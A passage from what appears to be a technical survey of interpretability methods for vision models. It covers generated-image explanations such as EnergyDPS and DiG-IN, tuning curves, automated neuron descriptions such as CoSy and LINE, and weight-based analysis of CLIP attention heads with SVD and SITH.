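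Similarity to the class name is also an odd measure of how good an explanation is, because a list of words that reveals a shortcut is likely to score lower than one that repeats the class name, as Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge. For the ViT, UNBOX found that scenes of people typing activate "space bar" whether or not the key is visible, and classrooms activate "library".

UNBOX's words were nearly as useful as DEXTER's for correcting bias, with worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. In those tests, the first prompt already named the subject, such as a bird. The method works less well when a classifier relies on something hard to describe. It failed on "howler monkey", apparently because the classifier responds to particular textures in dense foliage.

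An analyst who has the weights could use the same loop with a feature's activation in place of the class probability. They could then use commercial image generators, which don't provide gradients. UNBOX's published tests cover only output classes.

### Beyond the prompt

Because a prompt leaves many details of an image to chance, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, optimised the starting noise as well as separate prompt vectors for every denoising step. They used this method to find images on which two classifiers disagree.

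Augustin and colleagues compared a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet with a CLIP model that uses a Base ViT and was trained on two billion LAION pairs. The optimised images showed that this CLIP model labels a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge". They then searched LAION's photographs for similar scenes and found the same mistakes, so the errors weren't artefacts of the generator. A search through LAION could also be used to check mistakes found in OpenAI's CLIP, because the check only requires real images that produce the mistake.

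### The target distribution

DiffExplainer and DiG-IN look for images with high activation but don't specify how often each kind of image should appear. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with that question. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and $s(x)$ the feature's activation. They want a new distribution $q$ with an average activation of at least $m$ that otherwise stays as close as possible to $p$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

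$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

To see why, replace $p$ in the divergence using the definition of $q_\beta$. For any $q$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

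We choose $\beta \ge 0$ so that $q_\beta$ has an average activation of exactly $m$. Every permitted $q$ has an average of at least $m$, so its divergence from $p$ is at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$. The last term is zero for $q_\beta$ and positive for every other distribution, so $q_\beta$ is the closest. If natural images already have an average activation of $m$ or more, $\beta$ is zero and $q$ equals $p$.

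Suppose a feature responds to writing, and there are only three types of image. With $\beta = 1$, the calculation is:

| Type of image | $p$ | $s$ | $p\,e^{s}$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.67 |
| Street sign | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.18 |
| Page of print | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.15 |

The third column of numbers adds up to 1.346, and dividing each entry by this total gives $q$. Pages of print become about fifteen times as common, and the average activation rises from 0.12 to 0.63. A larger $\beta$ would make these pages even more common.

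Now suppose the generator's training data contained no pages of print, so their probability is zero. Zero times $e^{3\beta}$ is still zero, so the generator won't produce them at any value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, almost all of the samples become street signs. The analyst may well conclude that the feature detects street signs, and nothing in the images would reveal the mistake.

A real generator may give such images a tiny probability instead of zero. If pages of print had a probability of one in a billion, a $\beta$ above about 9.2 would make them the most common type. But the formula gives only how often they should appear, and a practical method still has to find them.

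### Steering each denoising step

EnergyDPS tries to draw samples from $q_\beta$. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS feeds this estimate, $\hat{x}_0$, into the vision model and calculates how changing the current noisy image $x_t$ would change the feature's activation. It then takes the usual denoising step, which leads to $x'_{t-1}$, and adds a small push:

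$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}s(\hat{x}_0),$$

where $\zeta_t$ sets the size of the push. The generator needs no further training, and the same procedure works for any feature with a gradient.

EnergyDPS aims to sample from $q_\beta$ but does so only approximately. Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion process with the right correction at every step would sample from it exactly. That correction depends on how the weighted images look after noise is added, which nobody can calculate in general, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient above instead. In the experiments, it also stopped applying this gradient whenever the activation exceeded a set limit.

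### The biases of retrieval and prompts

Zhou and colleagues use the same framework to criticise other ways of choosing images, such as keeping every image whose activation exceeds a threshold. In the example with three types of image, a threshold just above zero keeps the street signs and pages of print, in a ratio of nine to one, with an average activation of 1.2. Most of these images only just pass the threshold. The weighted distribution has the same average when $\beta = \log 4$, and consists of 47% images without writing, 19% street signs and 34% pages of print. Its divergence from natural images is 1.02, compared with 2.30 for the images selected by the threshold.

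A set that is closer to natural images isn't necessarily easier to interpret, though. Nearly half of the images in the weighted set contain no writing, which would make the feature harder to name. The problem is smaller at the high activations that EnergyDPS uses in practice.

They also show that moving the threshold slightly can make the KL divergence between the old and new sets infinite, since one set contains images that the other excludes. The actual change can still be small. In their test with artificial two-dimensional data, a small change in the target activation shifted between 1.7% and 3.5% of the probability with a threshold, and between 1.3% and 1.9% with the weighted distribution.

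Analysts more often look at only the few images with the highest activation, but these are extreme and may show only part of what the feature responds to. For one DINOv3 feature, EnergyDPS produced green surfaces and court markings at lower activations and tennis balls at higher ones. Someone who saw only the top images would probably call it a tennis ball feature. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't measure how common such shifts are.

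The objection to prompts follows from the equation for the divergence. Prompts can produce only a limited family of image distributions, and $q_\beta$ may not be among them. If it isn't, any prompt that reaches the required activation moves the images further from natural ones than necessary, by at least $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$. This matters most for features that are hard to put into words. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, the activation reached only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. DEXTER's own tests had mostly used output classes, which have names.

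In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also guided the images towards a detailed description of a great white shark. The images changed greatly to match the description, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They conclude that a text target can dominate the explanation. The result also weakens the case for their own method, because if very different images can activate a feature equally strongly, the generator largely determines which of them an analyst sees.

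### The EnergyDPS rating study

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which optimises an image while fixing its frequency spectrum. They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations, and adjusted the methods to reach similar activations. For each feature and method, raters saw four images without knowing how they had been made, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear it was from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear).

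| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The paper reports average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the averages for only the first three of the four human raters. The averages for all four are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. Every rater put EnergyDPS first, so that ranking is fairly convincing, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points among the human raters.

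The scores measure whether four images share a clear concept, but not whether that concept is the one the feature represents, so a generator that drew four dogs for every feature would score very well. The raters also didn't score real photographs, so the study can't show whether generated images are clearer than exemplars.

The experiment provides little evidence about plain ViTs or missing data. The appendix calls the model "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large" and describes activations from the twentieth layer of its second stage, on a 16 by 16 grid with 768 channels. Plain ViTs aren't divided into stages, so this appears to be a convolutional network, probably one of the ConvNeXt models that Meta released with the DINOv3 ViTs. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on a million ImageNet images, and the diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet. If DINOv3 has a feature for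 something found only in its Instagram images, the autoencoder may lack that feature and the diffusion model may be unable to generate images of it.

Steering is fast enough to use on a few features. On one high-end graphics card, generating an image took 96 seconds with EnergyDPS, 48 with MACO and 217 with DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, though a single pass can record the activations of every feature.

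### The generator's bias and the probe set's bias

To test the effect of the generator, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while another barely changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a generator trained on a narrow range of images can distort explanations.

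More worryingly, the faces-only generator still beat MACO, which scored 0.423 and 4.49, on both measures. Hardly any of 100 features from a general-purpose vision model can be specific to faces, so these measures evidently don't detect whether the images show the right thing. An analyst who chose a generator by image quality could easily choose the wrong one.

An analyst can miss a feature's real trigger if the probe set or generator lacks it, but the gap is easier to find in a probe set. An analyst who suspects that a feature responds to printed pages can search ImageNet for them and count the results. A generator can't be searched, so the analyst has to think of printed pages and then prompt for them. If the real trigger is missing from a probe set, the feature's activations may also be suspiciously low. With a generator, this warning sign may not appear, because the images can be adjusted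 until something else activates the feature strongly.

Generators have advantages too. They can combine things that rarely appear together in photographs and produce any number of examples at a chosen activation. A large generator also covers far more than ImageNet does. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's image-text pairs, which makes it a reasonable choice for studying OpenAI's CLIP.

CLIP poses a particular problem, however, because early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder. If an analyst optimises a prompt for a CLIP feature and the images show male students, the association between students and men could come from the feature, the text encoder or Stable Diffusion's training photographs. EnergyDPS avoids the text encoder by using a generator that takes no prompts. Repeating the analysis with generators trained on different image collections would also help, since those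 collections are less likely to have the same gaps.

Medical models are harder to study this way. Borycki and colleagues present ProDG as a solution for fields such as healthcare, where the original data is confidential, but they tested it on ImageNet and on photographs of birds, dogs and cars. They acknowledge that a specialised field needs its own generator. An ordinary photograph generator used to study RETFound might produce orange discs with plausible-looking blood vessels but no sign of the disease that the feature detects.

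Training a diffusion model to generate retinal images requires retinal photographs, and anyone who has enough of them could use them directly as a probe set. A generator is most useful when the people with the photographs can't share them. A hospital could train a diffusion model and release it instead of the photographs, after checking that it doesn't reproduce individual patients' images.

A photograph generator is unsuitable for studying a ViT trained on fractals, because almost none of its images resemble the training data. An analyst can instead use the formula to compute many fractals, measure the feature's activation on each, and weight each one by $e^{\beta s(x)}$. This approximates $q_\beta$ without a diffusion model, and the approximation improves with more fractals. With a large $\beta$, a few fractals would carry nearly all the weight, so studying the highest activations would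 require many more of them.

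## Testing an explanation with controlled synthetic images

A search for images that activate a feature ends with a guess, such as "this neuron detects curves". To test the guess, an analyst needs images that could prove it wrong. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 379 in layer 3b of the convolutional network InceptionV1 show clocks. The neuron might respond to clocks, to round objects or to curved lines in general. An analyst can distinguish these possibilities by using pictures of curves without clocks rather than more photographs of clocks.

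No web collection systematically provides controlled images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that ImageNet contains almost every imaginable curve but doesn't label orientation or radius. Two photographs with different curves also differ in background, colour and lighting. A model's original training images would have the same shortcomings, so an analyst without those images loses little at this stage.

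### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's response as one property of the image changes. Neuroscientists use tuning curves to study the visual system. For an artificial neuron, the analyst chooses a property $t$, makes images $x(t)$ that differ only in $t$, and plots the activation $a(x(t))$ against $t$.

Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of InceptionV1's curve neurons to rotated images. Each neuron responded most strongly at its own orientation, and as the image rotated, one neuron's response faded while another's rose.

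Rotating a photograph changes a curve's orientation but not its curvature, so the researchers also drew curves, varied the two properties independently, and plotted neuron 379's activation as a heatmap. Some drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations, as expected, because a tight arc contains more orientations than a nearly straight line. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so a single drawing is poor evidence.

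The neuron responds to curves with a wide range of radii and slightly to straight edges, so it might instead detect any shape that points in the right direction. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles and gradually rounded their corners. The angles activated the neuron when one of their sides had the right direction, but the strongest response grew with every step towards a smooth curve. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. These results are good evidence that the neuron detects curves.

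*Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the same series, describes curve neurons that its authors built by hand. It reports that these neurons and InceptionV1's respond similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

Drawings can mislead when they include too few shapes. Neuron 406 in the next layer looked like a detector of upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

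### Drawn shapes in vision transformers

Drawn shapes can also reveal how a model carries out a whole task. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) studied how ViTs judge whether two objects are the same. Each image showed two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the correct answer was "same" only if both shape and colour matched. A harder task showed two pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither.

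The researchers placed each object inside a single patch, or exactly four patches in models with smaller patches, so they knew which tokens represented it. In a photograph, an object's outline usually cuts across patches that also contain background. They fine-tuned each model on 6,400 images. CLIP and DINOv2 then reached at least 97% accuracy on new images in both tasks.

A Base version of CLIP processed the images in two stages. In the first half of the network, an object's patches mostly exchanged information with each other. Attention to the other object peaked around layer 6. In the harder task, attention within a pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked later.

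Drawing the images also made it easy to vary only colour or only shape. Lepori and colleagues used such images to find the part of the token vectors that represents each property. They copied that part from one image's vectors into another's and checked whether the model's answer changed as if they had repainted or reshaped the object. This worked in early layers, for colour and shape separately, but from layer 5 onwards it did no better than chance.

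In the harder task, a direction at layer 5 represents "different". Adding it to the tokens of a matching pair made the model treat the pair as different, while adding the direction for "same" had little effect. In later layers, a linear probe could still detect whether the pair matched, but adding the direction there no longer reliably changed the answer, so the probe alone would have been misleading about where the model uses this information.

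None of this required the training images of CLIP or DINOv2. However, the results describe models fine-tuned on drawings, and the downloaded weights may not have worked this way before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the two stages, because they did not appear clearly in the original DINO on the harder task or in a ViT trained from random weights on the easier one. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pre-training data matters, but they didn't test this.

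### Scoring a description with generated images

A few parameters are enough to draw a curve but not a birthday party. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead use a text-to-image model to test a neuron's description. They generate images from the description, usually 50, and compare the activations $b_1,\dots,b_m$ on these images with the activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ on ordinary photographs of many kinds:

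$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i<b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}.$$

Here AUROC compares generated images with photographs, and MAD is the difference between their average activations, divided by the standard deviation $s_a$ of the activations on the photographs.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output neurons, whose correct names are the class names. For a Base ViT trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.99 for correct names and 0.49 for random names. They then scored descriptions of neurons near the end of the network. INVERT, which chooses the label that best separates a neuron's activations, scored 0.89 on this ViT, compared with 0.78 for CLIP-Dissect. The order reversed on a small DINO model, where CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and INVERT 0.73. MILAN, which generates free-form captions, scored below 0.6 on both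 models. Some of its captions, such as "similar patterns", are hard to turn into a picture, so a low score may be partly due to the image generator.

The comparison photographs came from the validation set of the model's own training dataset. An analyst of CLIP would need to substitute other photographs, and the scores would depend on which ones they chose. The scores also don't penalise names that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the name "golden retriever" will score well, because most of the comparison photographs don't show dogs.

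### Proposing and testing descriptions automatically

Language models can also propose the descriptions. MAIA, an agent built on a language model that accepts images, designs its own series of experiments on a neuron, using tools to choose exemplars and to generate and edit images. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINE* that such agents are complex and hard to interpret, and they use a fixed loop instead.

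To explain a neuron, LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. A language model reads the list with its scores and proposes a new concept. A diffusion model generates five images of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds of this, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the top three, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept. For one neuron, the loop went from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". LINE needs only the neuron's activations, not the model's weights.

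Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on an ImageNet ViT and on DINOv3, whose training data isn't public. Besides CoSy's scores, they used a measure that involves no generated images. It is the correlation, across a dataset, between a neuron's activations and a separate vision-language model's estimates of how well each image matches the neuron's label.

| Method | ViT: AUROC | ViT: correlation | DINOv3: AUROC | DINOv3: correlation |
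|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.94 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.79 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 0.024 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.74 | 0.007 | 0.76 | 0.009 |

LINE scored highest on both measures, but its lead over INVERT was much less impressive without generated images. Zaigrajew and colleagues say the correlations suggest that LINE's labels fit the whole range of a neuron's activations. Correlations of about 0.03 are too weak to support this, even though a label for something rare can't be expected to correlate strongly across a whole dataset.

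Part of LINE's advantage in AUROC comes from using the same image generator as CoSy. When the researchers switched LINE to a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also picks the best of about twenty concepts using only five images of each, so the winning concept's score is probably too high. An analyst should retest that concept on new images, preferably from another generator.

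In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate the test from the search more clearly. They choose neurons that respond much more strongly to a few photographs than to typical ones, and group each neuron's top 20 photographs by similarity. They then use CLIP to suggest names for each group. To test a name, they generate images of it and measure the activation rate, which is the share of those images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the photographs in the probe set do.

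For a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. However, the method discards names whose rate is below the initial average and then recalculates the average, which is bound to raise it. Without this step the rate was 73%, which is the fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's, although the choice of neurons may still contribute to the difference. On an ImageNet ViT, the method's names for output neurons were slightly more similar to the class names than CLIP-Dissect's were (0.786 against 0.765).

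### Combining a few real images with many generated ones

An analyst may have some suitable photographs, but too few for a reliable test. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add generated images while limiting the harm to the test if those images are poor. One example is head 6 in layer 22 of a Large CLIP model that OpenCLIP trained on LAION data. Earlier research had linked this head to animals.

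To score an image $X$, they take what the head contributes to CLIP's output from each token, $h_i(X)$, and measure how far it points along the text vector $t$ for "a photo of an animal":

$$s(X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\langle h_i(X),\,t\rangle\big|,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The null hypothesis is that these scores have the same distribution for images with and without animals. The test statistic is the difference between the two average scores, divided by its standard error:

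$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\bar s_{\text{animal}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{animal}}/n_{\text{animal}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}}.$$

To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, they shuffle the labels "animal" and "other" 10,000 times and recalculate $\hat\Delta$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

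The researchers calculate one p-value from the real images alone, $p_{\text{real}}$, and another from the real and generated images together, $p_{\text{pooled}}$. They reject the null hypothesis if

$$p_{\text{real}}\le\alpha \quad\text{or}\quad \big(p_{\text{pooled}}\le\alpha \ \text{ and }\ p_{\text{real}}\le\alpha+\varepsilon\big).$$

In this example, $\alpha$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. If the real images give a p-value of 0.12, they are not enough by themselves for a rejection, but a pooled p-value of 0.01 would lead to one. If the real images give 0.20, no number of generated images can lead to a rejection.

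The rate of false alarms can't exceed 15%, however bad the generated images are, because every rejection requires $p_{\text{real}}$ to be at most 15%, and this happens at most 15% of the time if the null hypothesis is true. If the generated images closely match the real ones, the rate stays near 10%. Bashari and colleagues also prove that any method that kept the rate to 10% for every possible set of generated images could do essentially no better than one that ignores those images.

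With 100 generated images, the method detected the head's response to animals more often than a test of the real images alone at the 10% level, until there were about 45 real images and both almost always succeeded. But it did no better than a test of the real images alone at the 15% level, so the generated images added nothing here that a looser threshold wouldn't have. They were more useful in some of the paper's other examples.

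The conclusion about animals is also narrow, because the animals were three breeds of dog and the other images showed lighters, tennis balls and stinkhorn fungi. The score ignores the sign of each contribution, so a head that pushed the output strongly away from "animal" would also score highly.

The guarantee requires some real images and, as with a random probe set, applies only to the population they came from, which in this example is ImageNet.

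### Artefacts and unnatural images

A feature may respond to how an image was made rather than what it shows. Diffusion models can leave subtle patterns in their images or favour certain kinds of lighting and composition, and drawings look unlike anything in most training sets.

Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of the same 50 ImageNet classes in four classifiers, including a ViT. The generated images activated the correct output neurons slightly more than the photographs did, but the two sets of activations overlapped substantially. This supports using generated images to test output neurons of ImageNet classifiers, but the result may not hold for the inner features of CLIP or DINOv3.

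Results from synthetic images don't always hold for real photographs. Bashari and colleagues used realistic-looking generated pictures of Siberian huskies to set how many possible classes CLIP should list for an image, so that the list would include the correct class 95% of the time. On real photographs, the list included the correct class only about 60% of the time.

One control is to generate the comparison images with the same model. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 on photographs and 3 on generated pictures of golden retrievers. If it is also 3 on generated pictures of corgis, the difference is not specific to golden retrievers and may come from the generator. Near misses like the corgis also help detect names that are too narrow. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) use near misses to test whether a description is specific enough. For one neuron in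 a convolutional version of CLIP, they compared generated images of "NFL team merchandise" with images of related things, such as tennis team merchandise. The NFL images activated the neuron more in 98.4% of pairs.

Using the same generator doesn't remove every artefact, because a generator may introduce different artefacts for different subjects. Bashari and colleagues ran their test on two groups of images without animals. The head's scores were similar for real photographs of the two groups, but noticeably different for generated ones. Testing with generated images alone produced a very high rate of false alarms. An analyst can run the same check with any two groups that should score alike, and distrust the generated images if their scores differ.

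Another option is to remove the object from a real photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to do this when studying a ResNet-50. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching neuron to almost nothing. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture, so a change in activation could be hard to interpret. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph would show how much the editing itself affects the activation.

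A neuron may fail to respond to a drawing only because the drawing is too crude, so the best control is a more natural version of the same test. Lepori and colleagues rendered objects in three dimensions, with backgrounds, varied lighting and blur, and found similar stages of processing. A researcher studying neuron 379 sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. The photographs with clear curves in the right direction tended to activate the neuron most.

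Generated images are least reliable for specialised subjects. When Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, their method's activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial views differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture. An analyst of RETFound could instead paint small red dots onto public photographs of healthy retinas, varying the dots' size and number. Such dots resemble an early sign of diabetic eye disease. Grey dots in the same places would show whether the feature responds to the red dots or to any painted mark.

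## Reading features from the weights

Painting red dots onto retinal photographs shows how RETFound responds to red dots, but reveals nothing about features that nobody thought to test. The weights determine what a model computes on every image, so some researchers try to read features directly from them. The most detailed attempt in vision transformers concerns the attention heads of CLIP models, because CLIP's text encoder lets researchers describe in words what the heads produce.

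### What an attention head moves

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, study one matrix inside each attention head. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens that enter a layer, its heads together add

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{h} A^h X\, W_{VO}^h$$

to the residual stream. Each row of $A^h$ contains one token's attention weights, which depend on the image. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}^h$ combines two linear maps, one that turns a token into a short value vector and one that turns this value back into a full-length vector. It is the same for every image.

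Suppose one patch shows a red apple. The attention weights determine how much the CLS token receives from that patch, and the value-output matrix determines what it receives, perhaps the redness but not the shape. An analyst can therefore study which features a head can move without knowing where it moves them in any particular image.

In the Large version of CLIP with 14-pixel patches, a token has 1,024 entries and a value has only 64. The value-output matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, but everything passes through those 64 numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks such a matrix into at most 64 simple parts:

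$$W_{VO}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad x\,W_{VO}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i^{\top}.$$

The head measures how far a token $x$ points along the reading direction $u_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$ (called a singular value), and adds that amount of the writing direction $v_i$. The reading directions are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions.

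A matrix with two rows and two columns shows how this works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\8&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad WW^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}52&36\\36&73\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $WW^{\top}$ has eigenvalues 100 and 25, whose square roots, 10 and 5, are the strengths. Its eigenvectors are the reading directions, $u_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $u_2=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The writing directions are $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. For the token $x=(2,1)$, $x\cdot u_1=2$ and $x\cdot u_2=1$, so the head writes $10\times2=20$ along $v_1$ and $5\times1=5$ along $v_2$. Multiplying $x$ by $W$ directly also gives $(20,5)$.

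The decomposition also makes the model easy to edit. If the analyst sets the second strength to zero, the same token gives $(20,0)$, and the head no longer writes along $v_2$ for any input.

### Naming heads from their outputs

Before Gentile and colleagues built SITH on this decomposition, analysts named CLIP's heads by running images through the model. CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers and heads, and Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, first looked for the parts that contribute most. In the Large model, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward parts with their averages over ImageNet's validation set lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention layers' contributions also made little difference, except in the last four layers, so the researchers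 concentrated on the 64 heads in those layers.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes a head with sentences from a pool of 3,498, most of which ChatGPT wrote. It works as follows:

1. Run ImageNet photographs through CLIP and record the head's contribution $c_k$ to the vector of each image $k$.
2. For each sentence vector $t_j$, calculate how much the product $t_j\cdot c_k$ varies between images, and choose the sentence with the greatest variance.
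3. Remove the direction of this sentence from the contributions and from the remaining sentence vectors, then choose again.

TextSpan's first sentences for one head described places such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro, and those for another described numbers of people or objects. Judging by its sentences, head 6 of layer 22 deals with animals, and Bashari and colleagues later tested this head with generated images. With 60 sentences per head, the contributions along the sentence directions alone gave 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet. Some heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no single role, work only in combination with others, or represent something that no sentence in the pool describes.

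TextSpan can run on models whose training data is unavailable. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied it to several CLIP models, including OpenAI's. But if none of the photographs used show what a head responds to, the head's contribution hardly varies in the corresponding direction, and TextSpan will select sentences about something else.

### Naming directions from the weights

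SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads) describes the writing directions of an attention head's value-output matrix instead of the head's outputs. If a head can write information about printed letters, its 64 directions cover that information even if the analyst has no picture of a letter. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this. The directions come from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which has no random starting values, so different analysts get the same directions from the same weights, with two exceptions.

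One exception is the sign, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. The other arises when two strengths are equal. If both strengths in the example were 5, any two perpendicular reading directions would give a valid decomposition. When two strengths are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the corresponding directions by a large angle.

SITH first adjusts the weights to account for the layer normalisation before attention. It then passes each writing direction through CLIP's final normalisation and projection, as if the direction were the final CLS vector of an image. This gives a vector in the joint space where CLIP compares images with texts.

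Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of that space, so SITH subtracts the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each candidate concept. According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, the average image vector comes from the images in CC12M, so this step uses an image dataset even though Gentile and colleagues call their method fully data-free. The method probably depends only weakly on that dataset, since it uses a single average from it. An average over generated images might work as well, but that would need to be tested.

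The candidates come from ConceptNet 5.5, a public database with about 1.35 million words and phrases. The simplest approach would be to list the five concepts closest to a direction. But a direction for red apples might then get only words for red, so SITH instead approximates the direction $\hat v$ by a sum of a few concept vectors $\hat\gamma_i$ with non-negative weights $c_i$:

$$\hat v\approx\sum_{i\in S}c_i\,\hat\gamma_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0.$$

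It chooses the set $S$ one concept at a time, with an algorithm called COMP. Let $r$ be the part of $\hat v$ that the concepts chosen so far leave unexplained. The next concept is the one with the highest score,

$$\mathrm{score}(i)=r\cdot\hat\gamma_i+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\hat\gamma_i\cdot\hat\gamma_j.$$

The first term rewards concepts that account for what is still unexplained. The second rewards concepts that resemble those already chosen, and is zero in the first round. COMP then recalculates all the weights and repeats the process, usually until it has five concepts.

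Suppose COMP has selected "red" and must next select either "telephone" or "scarlet". "Telephone" fits the unexplained part slightly better (0.30 against 0.25), but "scarlet" is much more similar to "red" (0.7 against 0.1). With $\lambda=0.3$, the value used in most of the experiments, "telephone" scores 0.33 and "scarlet" 0.46, so COMP selects "scarlet".

### How well the descriptions fit

Gentile and colleagues tested SITH mainly on a Large CLIP model that OpenCLIP trained on two billion LAION pairs. They analysed the same four layers as TextSpan, which contain 64 heads and 4,096 writing directions. Many of the descriptions are clear. One direction in layer 22 combines "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "winter in valley". Another, in layer 20, combines "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests pairs of things. The main directions of head 11 in layer 23 concern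 letters of the alphabet, and the photographs most similar to them have those letters in their watermarks.

Other descriptions are less convincing. One direction in a head that seems to deal with materials combines "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron".

Gentile and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and its reconstruction, and asked a language model to rate how coherent each set of concepts was. Listing the closest concepts gave coherent sets that reconstructed the directions poorly. A standard algorithm without the second term in COMP's score reconstructed them better but gave less coherent sets. COMP offered the best compromise between coherence and reconstruction, though even 50 concepts didn't reconstruct every direction perfectly.

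The coherence ratings favour COMP because its score rewards similar concepts. If a direction represented both winter and zebras, COMP would tend to select five concepts about winter. The description would then look clearer than the direction is, as can happen when a neuron is named from too narrow a probe set. The reconstruction score would be lower, so analysts should check it alongside the coherence rating.

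A pool of 1.35 million concepts also produces some matches by chance. If the concept vectors were random and independent, the closest one to a random direction in CLIP's 768-dimensional joint space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17. Real concept vectors are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. An analyst could get a better estimate by running COMP on random directions and comparing the results with those for the real directions.

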